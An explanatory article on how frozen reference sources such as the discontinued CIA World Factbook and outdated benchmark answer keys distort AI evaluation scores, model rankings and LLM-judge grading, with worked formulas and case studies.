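# Evaluating AI systems against frozen reference sources after the world has changed

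## What is a frozen reference source, and how does it go out of date?

The World Factbook was a reference work that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) compiled on some 260 countries and territories. It gave each two or three pages, covering population, government, economy, geography and armed forces. According to the CIA's *Spotlighting The World Factbook as We Bid a Fond Farewell*, it began in 1962 as a classified publication, gained an unclassified companion in 1971 and went online in 1997, where it drew millions of views a year. From 2010 its staff updated the website every week. The CIA discontinued it on 4 February 2026, without warning or explanation.

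People used the Factbook for plain facts that they did not want to argue about. Kaur's CNN report, *CIA terminates World Factbook, overthrowing reference regime* (2026), described teachers who built lessons on it, travellers who checked security risks and vaccine advice, and Boston librarians who rated it the best single source for population figures. CNN's research desk had recently dropped subscriptions to other databases because the Factbook held similar information. When the head of that desk looked for a replacement, she tried Britannica's World Data and found that it used the Factbook as one of its sources. Information Today's *The U.S. Central Intelligence Agency unexpectedly discontinued its long-standing CIA World Factbook* also reported that some alternatives had taken part of their data from the Factbook, so a reader who switches may still get the same ageing figures.

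Copies of the World Factbook survive even though the CIA has taken down the website. In *Spotlighting The World Factbook as We Bid a Fond Farewell* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the CIA's notice, Willison objected that the agency had also taken down its archive of earlier editions. He then put the 2020 edition back online. The Internet Archive holds nearly 29,000 captures of the site since January 2017, according to Michigan Public's *The CIA World Factbook is dead* (2026). Mozilla Data Collective's *World Factbook (JSON)* (2026) is a machine-readable copy of the text as it stood on 23 January 2026.

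A frozen source is a document, database or answer key that nobody updates any more, or a fixed copy of one used in an evaluation. Its snapshot date is the date whose facts it records.

### Where AI systems depend on them

Frozen sources enter AI work through the tests that developers run and through the documents that deployed systems answer from.

A benchmark is a set of test questions and an answer key, which lists the reference answer that counts as correct for each question. A script asks the model every question and reports the share of its replies that match the key, without checking whether the key is still accurate.

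An evaluator can grade a reply by checking whether it contains the reference answer, as *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) did for factual questions. This method fails when a model words the answer differently ("the People's Republic" for "China"), so many evaluators now use an LLM judge, a second large language model (LLM) that receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and returns a verdict. EvalScope's documentation for *Chinese-SimpleQA*, a test of short factual questions in Chinese, gives this as the grading method. The judge can allow for differences in wording, but it still grades against the same reference answer.

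The model under test also has a date, its knowledge cutoff, which is the point where its training text ends. Its stored knowledge is what it can answer from that training alone, without documents or search. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives the cutoff of Claude Fable 5 as January 2026. For the later Fable 5.1, which the company released on 1 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a cutoff of June 2026, so the model was already more than two months behind at release. Jozefiak (2026), in *How Stale Is Your AI?*, looked up 20 current models in September and found an officially published cutoff for only 10 of them.

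Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common way around the cutoff. When a user asks a question, the system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the question in the model's input before the model answers. An operator can update the system by changing the documents, without retraining the model. If nobody changes them, the answers go out of date as the documents do. Mozilla Data Collective recommends its copy of the Factbook for this use, as a reliable "source of truth" on countries.

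Reference answers can go out of date only for time-sensitive questions, whose correct answers can change as the world changes. An example is a question asking for the name of a head of government. Some benchmark builders try to leave such questions out. *Chinese SafetyQA* (2024), a test of safety knowledge in Chinese, lists "static" as a design feature, meaning that its reference answers should stay the same over time.

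### The four dates

Judging whether a reference answer is still right requires four dates, and one question in SelfAware, a benchmark by Yin and colleagues, involves all four. SelfAware tests whether models recognise questions that have no answer. It mixes 1,032 unanswerable questions with 2,337 answerable ones taken from three datasets published between 2016 and 2018. The question, one of the answerable ones, is "What is the most populated country in the world?" Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *When Benchmarks Age* that the reference answer is China but the correct answer is now India.

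| Date | Meaning | For the SelfAware question |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot date | The date whose facts the source records | 2018 or earlier, because the question comes from an older dataset |
| Knowledge cutoff | The date up to which the model's training data reach | Varies by model; August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 |
| Day of the test | When someone puts the question to the model | For example, a day in July 2025, when Jiang and colleagues checked the key against current facts |
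| As-of date | The date for which the question seeks the truth | Unstated, so by default the day of the test |

SelfAware's release date, May 2023, is not a reliable guide to the date its answers describe. On 24 April 2023, the United Nations' *India to overtake China as world's most populous country in April 2023* (2023) projected that India's population would reach 1,425,775,850 by the end of the month, matching and then passing China's. The UN statisticians warned that the exact date was approximate, but by their central estimate, SelfAware's answer about the most populous country was already out of date when the benchmark appeared.

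The score also depends on when the model was trained and when it is tested. If a model whose training data end in 2021 is asked in 2025 which country has the most people, it will probably answer "China" and earn the point, although that answer is no longer true. A model trained on data from 2024 will probably answer "India" and lose the point. Someone reading the two scores would conclude that the older model knows more about the world's population.

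Changing the as-of date changes the correct answer. *India overtakes China as the world's most populous country*, a policy brief from the UN's department for economic and social affairs (UN DESA), puts China ahead in 1970, with 823 million people to India's 558 million. It puts India ahead in 2023, by 1,429 million to 1,426 million, and projects a lead of 1,670 million to 1,313 million in 2050. If the question specifies 1970, "China" is correct no matter when it is asked. The margin in 2023 was only about three million people, so a grader that year might reasonably have accepted either country. The gap is now too wide for that. The Japanese research centre JIRCAS puts India at about 1.48 billion and China at 1.41 billion, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) also places India ahead of China.

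### Four ways a source ages

A frozen source usually goes out of date gradually, one entry after another, as officeholders die or lose elections, one city outgrows another, and companies merge. A prominent entry in the last Factbook was outdated in less than four weeks. CBS News' *CIA World Factbook, trusted source of knowledge about nations* noted that the archived page for Iran still listed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei as head of government, although he reportedly died in US and Israeli strikes on 1 March 2026. Outdated entries accumulate over the years. In each of five popular benchmarks that Jiang and colleagues checked, at least 24 per cent of the time-sensitive questions had outdated answers by July 2025.

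Scheduled revision works differently because it can change many answers on one day, even if nothing happened in the world that day. The UN periodically reissues its population estimates and projections. *China's baby bust is so dramatic* (Gordon, 2022) reported that the 2022 update moved the date when India was expected to pass China in population four years earlier, to 2023. Any answer key with the old date became outdated when the update was published. Evaluators can plan for this kind of change, since the publisher usually announces when the next edition is due. However, the underlying data may not arrive on schedule. India postponed its 2021 census because of the pandemic, so the 2023 estimates for the world's largest population relied on an older count.

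Sometimes new evidence overturns an answer that experts regarded as settled. Doctors long blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium caused many of them. A grader using a medical exam key from 1975 would mark the bacterial answer wrong. Nobody could have scheduled an update for that discovery, and the facts did not change gradually in a way that periodic checks could have caught. Even a benchmark labeled "static" can therefore go out of date, because its builders can exclude questions about officeholders and populations but cannot know which accepted answers new evidence will overturn.

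The same thing can happen to a question that experts regarded as open. Yin and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 of SelfAware's unanswerable questions by type and placed a quarter of them under "no scientific consensus". Their example is whether we are alone in the universe. The right response today is to admit uncertainty, but one good observation would change that.

Finally, when maintenance ends, nobody corrects the source as facts change. While the CIA revised the Factbook weekly, a change of government made an entry wrong for a matter of days; now the entry stays wrong in every copy. Information Today noted, about the Internet Archive's rescue effort, that preserving a source is not the same as updating it. The end of maintenance can also be hard to notice, because some successor sites combine old and new material. The Data Rescue Project's *World Factbook*, a catalogue page of surviving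 copies and replacements, describes one called Databook, in which 41 of 242 indicators carry over the Factbook's fields, alongside live sources. A single country page on such a site can have several snapshot dates.

When the US Census Bureau ended its *Statistical Abstract of the United States* with the 2012 edition, it directed readers to the organisations named under each table, where they could still find current figures. The CIA gave readers less help when it closed the Factbook, redirecting every page to a farewell notice.

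### Expired, mistaken and leaked answers

An expired answer is a reference answer that was correct at the snapshot date but no longer is. Answer keys also contain mistakes, which were already wrong when they were written. The two differ in their validity interval, the period during which a statement is true or in force. SelfAware's answer of China expired, because China was the most populous country throughout 2016 to 2018. Brazil would have been a mistake, because it would be wrong for any date. An evaluator can keep an expired answer by adding the date to the question, but has to correct or discard a mistake.

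The ulcer case falls between the two. Bacteria also caused ulcers in 1975, so the old answer was never true. But the evidence at the time supported it, and it makes practical sense to treat it as expired. Whoever wrote the key made no mistake, and the item still works as a question about what doctors believed in 1975.

Leakage, also called contamination, occurs when a benchmark's questions and answers end up in a model's training data. The model can then reproduce answers it would otherwise have missed. Leakage is a different fault from expiry, since every answer in a leaked key may be up to date. It tends to raise scores, while expiry lowers the scores of models with recent knowledge. The two faults can also occur together. For example, a model that had memorised SelfAware would reply "China" and get full credit for a false statement.

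### Wrong scores and wrong behaviour

An outdated source does harm in two ways. When evaluators use it as the answer key, it produces wrong scores, which mislead the researchers, buyers and regulators who read the results. When a system answers from it, the system misleads the user with a wrong answer. An evaluator who kept the replies can regrade them against a newer key, but the user may already have acted on the answer.

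How much a wrong score matters depends on what the score measures. A model does well on F1, SelfAware's main measure, by identifying unanswerable questions without flagging answerable ones. The replies "China" and "India" have the same effect on F1, since both treat the question as answerable. The expired answer affects only the separate accuracy score for factual questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026), a paper on training models to decline questions they cannot answer, still uses SelfAware but reports results only for the unanswerable questions, so the population question does not affect them.

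The Factbook copy of 23 January 2026 could do both kinds of harm. If an evaluator used it in December 2026 to write a quiz that asked who leads Iran, the reference answer would be Khamenei, and a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong. If a company used the file as the source for a RAG assistant, Claude Fable 5, with a cutoff of January 2026, would most likely repeat the old entry because nothing in its stored knowledge contradicts it. Fable 5.1's training data run to June, so its stored knowledge would probably contradict the entry, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. More recent training does not guarantee the right answer. When Jiang and colleagues gave models the old passages that accompany one benchmark's questions, the models' replies shifted towards the outdated answers.

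## How far does an outdated answer key distort scores and rankings?

Jiang and colleagues, who spotted the expired SelfAware answer about the most populous country, also measured how much outdated answers change language models' scores. They tested seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, all released between July 2023 and September 2024 and all small and old by current standards. Besides SelfAware, they used TriviaQA (2017), a set of quiz questions; BoolQ (2019), yes/no questions that each come with a short passage; Natural Questions (2019), questions people had typed into a search engine; and TruthfulQA (2022), whose questions invite common misconceptions.

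One of the eight models, Qwen2.5-14B, first classified every question three times and flagged those it labelled time-sensitive at least twice. On 18 and 19 July 2025 a search program looked up the current answer to each flagged question, on Wikipedia where possible and otherwise through Google. An LLM judge then compared the current answer, the reference answer and each model's reply in pairs, and recorded whether each pair stated the same fact.

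### Three measures of an ageing key

A benchmark has $n$ time-sensitive questions. For question $i$, $y_i$ is the reference answer, $y_i^*$ is the current answer from the web, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's reply. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The Dataset Drift Score (DDS) is the share of time-sensitive questions whose reference answer differs from the current one:

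$$\mathrm{DDS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[y_i \neq y_i^*]$$

DDS depends only on the benchmark and the date. The Evaluation Misleading Rate (EMR) depends on the model as well. It is the share of time-sensitive questions on which the model gives the current answer and loses the point for it:

$$\mathrm{EMR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^* \text{ and } \hat{y}_i \neq y_i]$$

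The Temporal Alignment Gap (TAG) is the rate at which the model matches current facts, minus the rate at which it matches the key:

$$\mathrm{TAG} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^*] \; - \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

For the population question, the answer "India" raises both EMR and TAG, "China" lowers TAG but doesn't change EMR, and "Brazil" affects neither. EMR therefore counts only the points a model wrongly loses, while TAG also subtracts the points it wrongly gains. When TAG is positive, the old key understates the model's accuracy.

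The reported DDS ranged from 24.19 per cent for Natural Questions to 63.78 per cent for BoolQ, with SelfAware at 28.26, TruthfulQA at 36.88 and TriviaQA at 37.05. EMR ranged from 7.56 per cent (Llama-3.1-8B on BoolQ) to 24.06 per cent (GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions). TAG was positive in about 70 per cent of model-benchmark pairs.

BoolQ is also the benchmark whose old passages drew the models' replies towards outdated answers. The models saw only the question in the results so far. When the passage was added, TAG fell from 2.67 to -12.22 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, from 4.89 to -15.78 for Ministral-8B and from 4.44 to -14.89 for GPT-4o-mini, but hardly changed for Llama-2-7B. Part of the fall may not come from the age of the passages. If the web lookup returned a wrong answer and the key was still right, a passage that helps the model answer correctly also lowers TAG. Lookup errors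 were probably too rare to be the main cause of a drop of 15 to 20 points. For four of the eight models, the old key therefore gives scores that are too low without the passages and too high with them.

### How much of a whole benchmark is affected

A peer reviewer of Jiang and colleagues' paper objected in November 2025 that these percentages cover only the time-sensitive questions, which are a minority. The reviewer multiplied the time-sensitive share of each benchmark by its DDS to get the expired share of the whole benchmark. The results ranged from 0.82 per cent for TriviaQA to 8.77 per cent for BoolQ, and were below 3.2 per cent for three of the five benchmarks. The reviewer asked the authors to be open about this and to compare the effect with the ordinary noise in test scores.

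The authors replied that the reviewer's product understates the damage, which should be measured only on time-sensitive questions because outdated answers can't affect the others. They wrote that models are still "regularly penalized for being correct" even where the product is below 3 per cent. They added that old passages also do harm that counting time-sensitive questions does not measure.

The right denominator depends on what is being measured. The time-sensitive questions alone show how well a model knows current officeholders, but a leaderboard shows the score on the whole benchmark, and the reviewer is right about that score. The claim that the product understates the damage to it cannot be correct, because a model can lose a point for a current answer only if the key is out of date. EMR therefore cannot exceed DDS, and the points a model loses overall cannot exceed the expired share.

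The table applies this arithmetic to GPT-4o-mini. The fourth column is the reviewer's product. The fifth column multiplies the time-sensitive share by EMR, which gives how many points of total score the model lost for giving current answers. The last column uses TAG instead of EMR, which subtracts the points the model gained for giving outdated answers.

| Benchmark | Time-sensitive share | DDS as reported | Expired share of whole | Points lost | Net understatement |
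|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| BoolQ | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Natural Questions | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| SelfAware | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% | 2.5 | 1.7 |

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so a score near 50 per cent has a sampling margin of about 3.4 points either way. The 4.5 points lost exceed that margin, while the net loss of 3.1 points is slightly below it. TriviaQA has 11,313 questions and a margin of about 0.9 points, which is more than the model loses there to expired answers. But sampling noise can raise or lower a score, whereas an expired key shifts the same model's score in the same direction on every run.

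The reply's example of a harmful passage is less convincing than the rest of the reply. A BoolQ question asks whether viewers have to pay to use the ITV Hub, a British television streaming service, and the reference answer is yes. The passage describes ITV Hub+, a paid subscription for watching without adverts. If people could pay to avoid adverts, the basic service was presumably free, in which case the reference answer was wrong from the start. DDS still counts such an item as outdated because it only compares the reference answer with the web.

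### Errors in the measurement itself

Dividing EMR by DDS gives the share of expired questions on which the model knew the current answer. For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, that is 24.06 divided by 24.19, or 99.5 per cent, which would mean the model gave the current answer to 192 of 193 expired questions. It correctly answered only 103, or 17 per cent, of the other 605 time-sensitive questions, whose answers had not changed. It is hard to believe that the model would do so much better on the questions whose answers had changed.

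The error is probably in the published DDS, which seems too low for Natural Questions and too high for BoolQ. When a reply matches the current answer or the reference answer but not both, the two answers must differ. On Natural Questions, 24.06 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's replies match only the current answer and 11.02 per cent match only the reference answer, so at least 35 per cent of the reference answers must be out of date. On BoolQ, 60.67 per cent of the model's replies match both answers, which can happen only where the two agree. At most 39 per cent of BoolQ's reference answers can therefore be out of date, but the reported figure is 63.78 per cent.

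BoolQ allows a closer estimate, because any yes/no reply to a question with an expired answer must match either the old answer or the new one. Those two groups of replies add up to between 26 and 30 per cent for each of the eight models. Both doubtful DDS values also match, to the second decimal, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against current facts on the same two benchmarks, so someone may have copied the wrong row. On the corrected figures, about 4 per cent of all BoolQ questions have expired, compared with the reviewer's 8.8 per cent, and at least 3.6 per cent of Natural Questions, compared with the reviewer's 2.5 per cent. The 99.5 per cent figure drops to 69 per cent at most. The last two columns of the table do not use DDS, so they are unchanged.

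These checks assume that the LLM judge was consistent. It was right in 97 per cent of the cases that people checked, so its errors could explain a discrepancy of a point or two, but the discrepancies here are 11 and 24 points.

The lookup of current answers was less reliable than the judge. Human annotators checked 105 of these answers and accepted 89.5 per cent. The annotators' agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so even people found it hard to tell whether an answer was right. A wrong lookup will usually differ from a correct key and so count as an expired answer. If one lookup in ten is wrong, a benchmark with no expired answers could show a DDS of 10 per cent.

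There were also errors in the other direction. The prompt that decided when to stop searching accepted facts "even if the data is not the most recent", and some expired answers must have passed as current in this way. (A second lookup would at least be cheap: the one for Natural Questions cost about 50 US dollars.)

Two of the eight tested models also helped produce the current answers. GPT-4o-mini extracted them from Wikipedia pages and Qwen2.5-14B from Google results. These two have the highest average EMR, which may be because they have more current knowledge. But if a model filled a gap in the search results from memory, its later test answer would match the one it had supplied, and EMR would count that match as up-to-date knowledge.

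### A formula for the distortion

The size of the distortion follows from three quantities, and an evaluator can estimate them for any key. Suppose that a share $p$ of all the items in a benchmark has expired. On those items a model gives the current answer at rate $a$ and the old answer at rate $b$, and otherwise says something else. On the live items, those whose answers still hold, it is right at rate $c$. If the grader follows the key, which LLM judges do not always do, then

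$$\text{observed score} = (1-p)\,c + p\,b$$

$$\text{true score} = (1-p)\,c + p\,a$$

$$\text{observed} - \text{true} = p\,(b - a)$$

The accuracy on live items cancels out. If $t$ is the share of items that are time-sensitive, then in terms of the earlier measures, $p = t \times \mathrm{DDS}$, $pa = t \times \mathrm{EMR}$, and the distortion is $-t \times \mathrm{TAG}$.

On TriviaQA, where the published figures are consistent, GPT-4o-mini has $a$ = 54 per cent and $b$ = 33 per cent. Its distortion, $p(b - a)$, is therefore 0.82 per cent times -0.21, a loss of about 0.2 points. A model that gave old and current answers equally often would get its true score even from an outdated key, because the errors would cancel out. The distortion cannot exceed $p$ in either direction.

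An expired key also limits the score that an up-to-date model can reach. A model that answers every live item correctly and always gives the current answer has $c = 1$, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so it scores $1 - p$. On TruthfulQA that would be about 93 per cent by the reported figures. A model that scores higher must have given some outdated answers, either because its knowledge is old or because it has seen the key.

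Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a case much like the second. They used 114 models to examine reference answers in seven benchmarks that were wrong for any reason. Some of the models were reward models, which developers train to score other models' replies. One of these, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with 78 per cent of the wrong answers that the audit detected, compared with 38 per cent for its peers. Land and Bikel suspect contamination, or tuning too closely to the benchmark, and say they cannot tell which from the replies alone. In either case, if 5 per cent of a key is wrong, an extra 40 percentage points of agreement with the wrong part adds 2 points to the total score.

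### When a ranking reverses

An outdated key can change the order of two models because it may raise or lower their scores by different amounts. Suppose 8 per cent of a benchmark's answers have expired. Model A is slightly better than Model B on the items that are still current, but B may score higher overall because it mostly gives the old answers to the expired items, while A mostly gives up-to-date ones.

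| | Right on live items ($c$) | Current answer on expired items ($a$) | Old answer on expired items ($b$) | Observed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% | 10% | 74.4 | 79.2 |
| Model B | 78% | 10% | 70% | 77.4 | 72.6 |

A's observed score is 0.92 × 80 + 0.08 × 10 = 74.4, and its true score, with 70 in place of 10, is 79.2. B leads by 3.0 points on the old key, although A is better by 6.6. A leads by only two points on live items, so the order reverses once more than 3.2 per cent of the items have expired.

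The key changes the gap between two models by

$$p\,\big[(b_A - a_A) - (b_B - a_B)\big]$$

If both models have the same difference between $b$ and $a$, the outdated key doesn't change the gap between their scores, however low both scores are. This is often roughly true of two models of similar age and training. It fails when an evaluator compares an older model with a newer one, which is a common use of a fixed benchmark. In the worst case, where one model always gives the current answer and the other always gives the old one, the gap changes by $2p$. Outdated answers therefore can't reverse a lead larger than $2p$, whichever answers the models give. That threshold is about 1.6 points for TriviaQA and about 14 for TruthfulQA.

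Measured changes in the gap between models are well below the worst case. Among the eight models Jiang and colleagues tested, the largest change between any two was about 4.5 points on TruthfulQA, between GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B, and about 0.3 points on TriviaQA. But on the time-sensitive questions in BoolQ, the order of two models reversed. Llama-3.1-8B beat Qwen2.5-14B by 70.0 per cent to 59.1 under the old key, while Qwen2.5-14B won by 63.8 to 57.6 when answers were scored against current facts. Over the whole of BoolQ, the old key shifted the gap by about 2.4 points in the Llama model's favour, enough to change the order of two models that are otherwise close.

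The average change in score across models can hide changes in their ranking. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), which removed faulty tasks from benchmarks and recomputed the scores, reports that models' scores moved by different amounts and even in different directions. An average shift of one point could therefore leave the ranking unchanged or thoroughly reorder it. Evaluators who correct an answer key should publish the new ranking along with the average change.

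Builders can also keep $p$ small from the start. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes how the SimpleQA benchmark was screened. An automatic classifier and the question writers first screened out questions whose answers could change, and then a second person had to confirm that each remaining question was timeless. The paper estimates that about 3 per cent of the finished benchmark is faulty for any reason. Even if every fault had the same effect as an expired answer, a lead of more than 6 points would still hold. However, more answers may have expired since the 2024 estimate.

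### Benchmarks built on a frozen database

Some benchmarks get their answers from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a link labelled "president" from Peru to a person. Developers use these benchmarks to test systems that retrieve facts from such graphs before answering. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 of these benchmarks by hand. Two annotators reviewed each pair separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 57 per cent of the pairs correct on average. For WebQSP and CWQ, the two most popular benchmarks in the field, the figures were 52 and 49 per cent. About 30 systems published between 2023 and 2025 reported results on one or both.

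WebQSP and CWQ are built on Freebase, a knowledge graph that has not been maintained since 2016. Five of the other benchmarks are too, and one more uses it in part. One WebQSP question is "Who is the president of Peru now?", and its reference answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. CWQ's builders made their harder questions from WebQSP's, which is how faults in one key spread to the next. Land and Bikel found that errors in older mathematics and knowledge tests also reappear unchanged in benchmarks that reuse their questions.

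The remaining 43 per cent mixes expired answers with other faults, so it can't be used as $p$ in the formula. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many there were of each. Some answers were wrong from the start. For example, WebQSP's key gives "2005" as the answer to where Andy Murray began playing tennis. Others are incomplete, such as the answer to a question about the animals on the British coat of arms, which includes the lion but not the unicorn. The annotators also marked down questions that were too vague to answer.

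Age does not explain the differences between the benchmarks either. The newest, Dynamic-KGQA from 2025, scored 45 per cent, while FreeBaseQA, built on the abandoned database, scored almost 99. Even FreeBaseQA still lists Karl Lagerfeld, who died in 2019, as the current creative director of Chanel. Most of the benchmarks were sampled at only 60 pairs, so their scores have a margin of error of up to 13 points either way.

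These faults also affect rankings differently. When the key's answer was always wrong, hardly any model gives it unless it has seen the key, so all models lose about the same number of points and their order mostly stays the same. When the key is incomplete, models get credit only if they happen to name the listed item, which adds noise. When an answer has expired, scores depend on how old each model's information is, which can put the wrong model first.

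A system that looks up its answers in Freebase, a frozen database, will find Humala and score the point, because the database and the answer key are equally old. A language model that answers from more recent knowledge will lose the point. If a developer then reports that adding the database improved the model's score, some of that improvement may exist only because the answer key came from the same database.

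### One event, many expired answers

A single result made a whole family of textbook answers in theoretical computer science out of date. Eleven months earlier, Jiang and colleagues had defended their choice of factual questions to reviewers by saying that other fields, including mathematics, "do not show temporal drift".

The result concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem about logical formulas. Each formula is a list of conditions with three alternatives each, and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the $n$ variables satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes about $2^n$ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which most specialists believed. It says that no method can do fundamentally better, meaning that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$.

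The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI had refuted the hypothesis in the last week of October 2026. The new algorithm runs in time $2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$, apart from a much smaller factor. As $n$ grows, the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for any fixed $c > 0$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered.

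An evaluator using a computer science exam from 2025 now has to check each statement in the answer key, because the refutation did not affect all related answers in the same way.

| Statement in a key from 2025 | Status after October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some $c > 0$ | False |
| If ETH holds, then finding the largest fully connected group in a network of $n$ points (the Clique problem) takes time $2^{\Omega(n)}$, that is, exponential in $n$ | Still true |
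| Clique takes time $2^{\Omega(n)}$ | Unknown, and no longer supported by ETH |
| The best known algorithm for the Traveling Salesman problem takes roughly $2^n$ steps | Still true |

The second statement is still correct because its proof showed only what would follow from ETH, without relying on ETH being true. The third statement is the easiest to get wrong. As Fortnow points out, the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false. The correct answer to the Clique question is now that nobody knows, so a grader who changed the outdated "yes" to "no" would have no basis for doing so.

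Several answers can also become outdated at once when researchers have proved that they depend on each other. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Fortnow's co-author Bill Gasarch printed a text he had written about two years earlier and left unpublished. It described three widely held beliefs, all of which October's results overturned. One was that 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, has no algorithm substantially faster than $n^2$ steps. Anthropic found one that takes about $n^{1.9992}$. Some 15 to 20 other problems are equivalent to 3SUM, meaning that either all of them have such an algorithm or none does. The equivalence still holds, but the answer for each problem has changed from a presumed "no" to "yes".

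Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. An older answer key that lists any of those problems as open is now wrong about them. But the AI solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it was given, so most "this is an open problem" answers in an old key are still correct.

When many answers become outdated together, the usual margins of error are too small because they are calculated as if each question tested a separate piece of knowledge. Suppose 20 questions in a test of 500 depend on one event. A model with information about the event may give 20 current answers, while a model without it may give 20 old ones, so this one event can create a 4-percentage-point difference between their scores.

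A model that knows about a change may still give the outdated answer. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and replaced its 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321, which made thousands of addresses out of date in a day. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 models about such addresses and found at least 20 that knew of the reform. When asked simply which province an old address belongs to, 14 of these 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11 per cent of cases ($a$ in the formula) and only the old one in 14 to 100 per cent ($b$), depending on the model. A key from June 2025 would have marked those old answers correct and inflated the models' scores. When Phan and Nguyen began the question with a post-reform date, the share of new-province answers rose to as much as 100 per cent. The same model can therefore gain or lose from an old key depending on how the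 evaluator words the question.

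## Can a language model grade fairly against an outdated reference?

The formula for the distortion assumes that the grader follows the answer key. An LLM judge may instead rely on its own stored knowledge. Grading then involves three dates: the key's snapshot date, the replying model's knowledge cutoff, and the judge's knowledge cutoff.

If a model correctly answers "India" to SelfAware's question about the most populous country, its grade depends on the answer key, the judge model's stored knowledge, and which of the two the judge uses.

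| Reference answer | Judge's stored knowledge | Verdict if the judge follows the key | Verdict if the judge follows its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "China" (expired) | "India" | Wrong | Right |
| "China" (expired) | "China" (out of date) | Wrong | Wrong |
| "India" (corrected) | "India" | Right | Right |
| "India" (corrected) | "China" (out of date) | Right | Wrong |

A judge that overrides the key accepts a correct answer in the first row, but in the last row it rejects one even though the key has been updated. If the answer has changed more than once, as with the president of Peru, the key and the judge can have different outdated names, and the judge will reject a correct reply whether it relies on the key or on its own knowledge.

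Evaluators usually want the judge to follow the key. The grading prompt in *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), for example, prohibits outside knowledge. Ordinary spot checks rarely show whether a judge complies, since the key and the judge's knowledge mostly agree. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports that a manual check of 30 Gemini 2.5 Flash verdicts found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the key was for a question about the cast of the 2003 film. The judge ignored the key and passed a reply about the characters in the story.

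A judge's own knowledge is unreliable for recent facts. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) gave models bibliography entries and asked whether each one was genuine, without an answer key. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41 per cent of the real entries in the main set, nearly all from 2021 to 2023, and 76 per cent of those from 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which have later cutoffs, flagged only 12 and 7 per cent of the recent papers, though they may have memorised those records. Reminding the models of their cutoff reduced the false flags, but mostly because the models then declined to decide. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), the judge first answered the question and then graded against its own answer. This improved its grading when its answer was right and worsened it when its answer was wrong.

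### What judges do with a false key

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created conflicts between judges and the answer key by replacing the reference answers with false ones. They used about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (search queries), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (school science), and 452 from FreshQA, whose answers change at different speeds. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same dataset, so the reference answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* might become the actor Bing Russell. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a mistake that a person might make. The researchers kept only false answers that none of their thirteen judges accepted as correct.

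Each judge graded two replies per question, one giving the true answer and one giving the false answer. It did so once with the original key and once with the swapped key. The instructions were to grade by the key, so under a swapped key the judge should pass the false reply and fail the true one:

$$\text{accuracy under the swapped key} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of false replies passed} + \text{share of true replies failed})$$

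On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 per cent. A judge that failed every reply would score 50 per cent, so GPT-4o's overall accuracy is ambiguous. The separate rates for the two replies show how each judge graded.

| Judge (SciQ, random swaps) | False replies passed | True replies passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
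| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% | 35.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | 92.7% | 76.0% | 58.3% |

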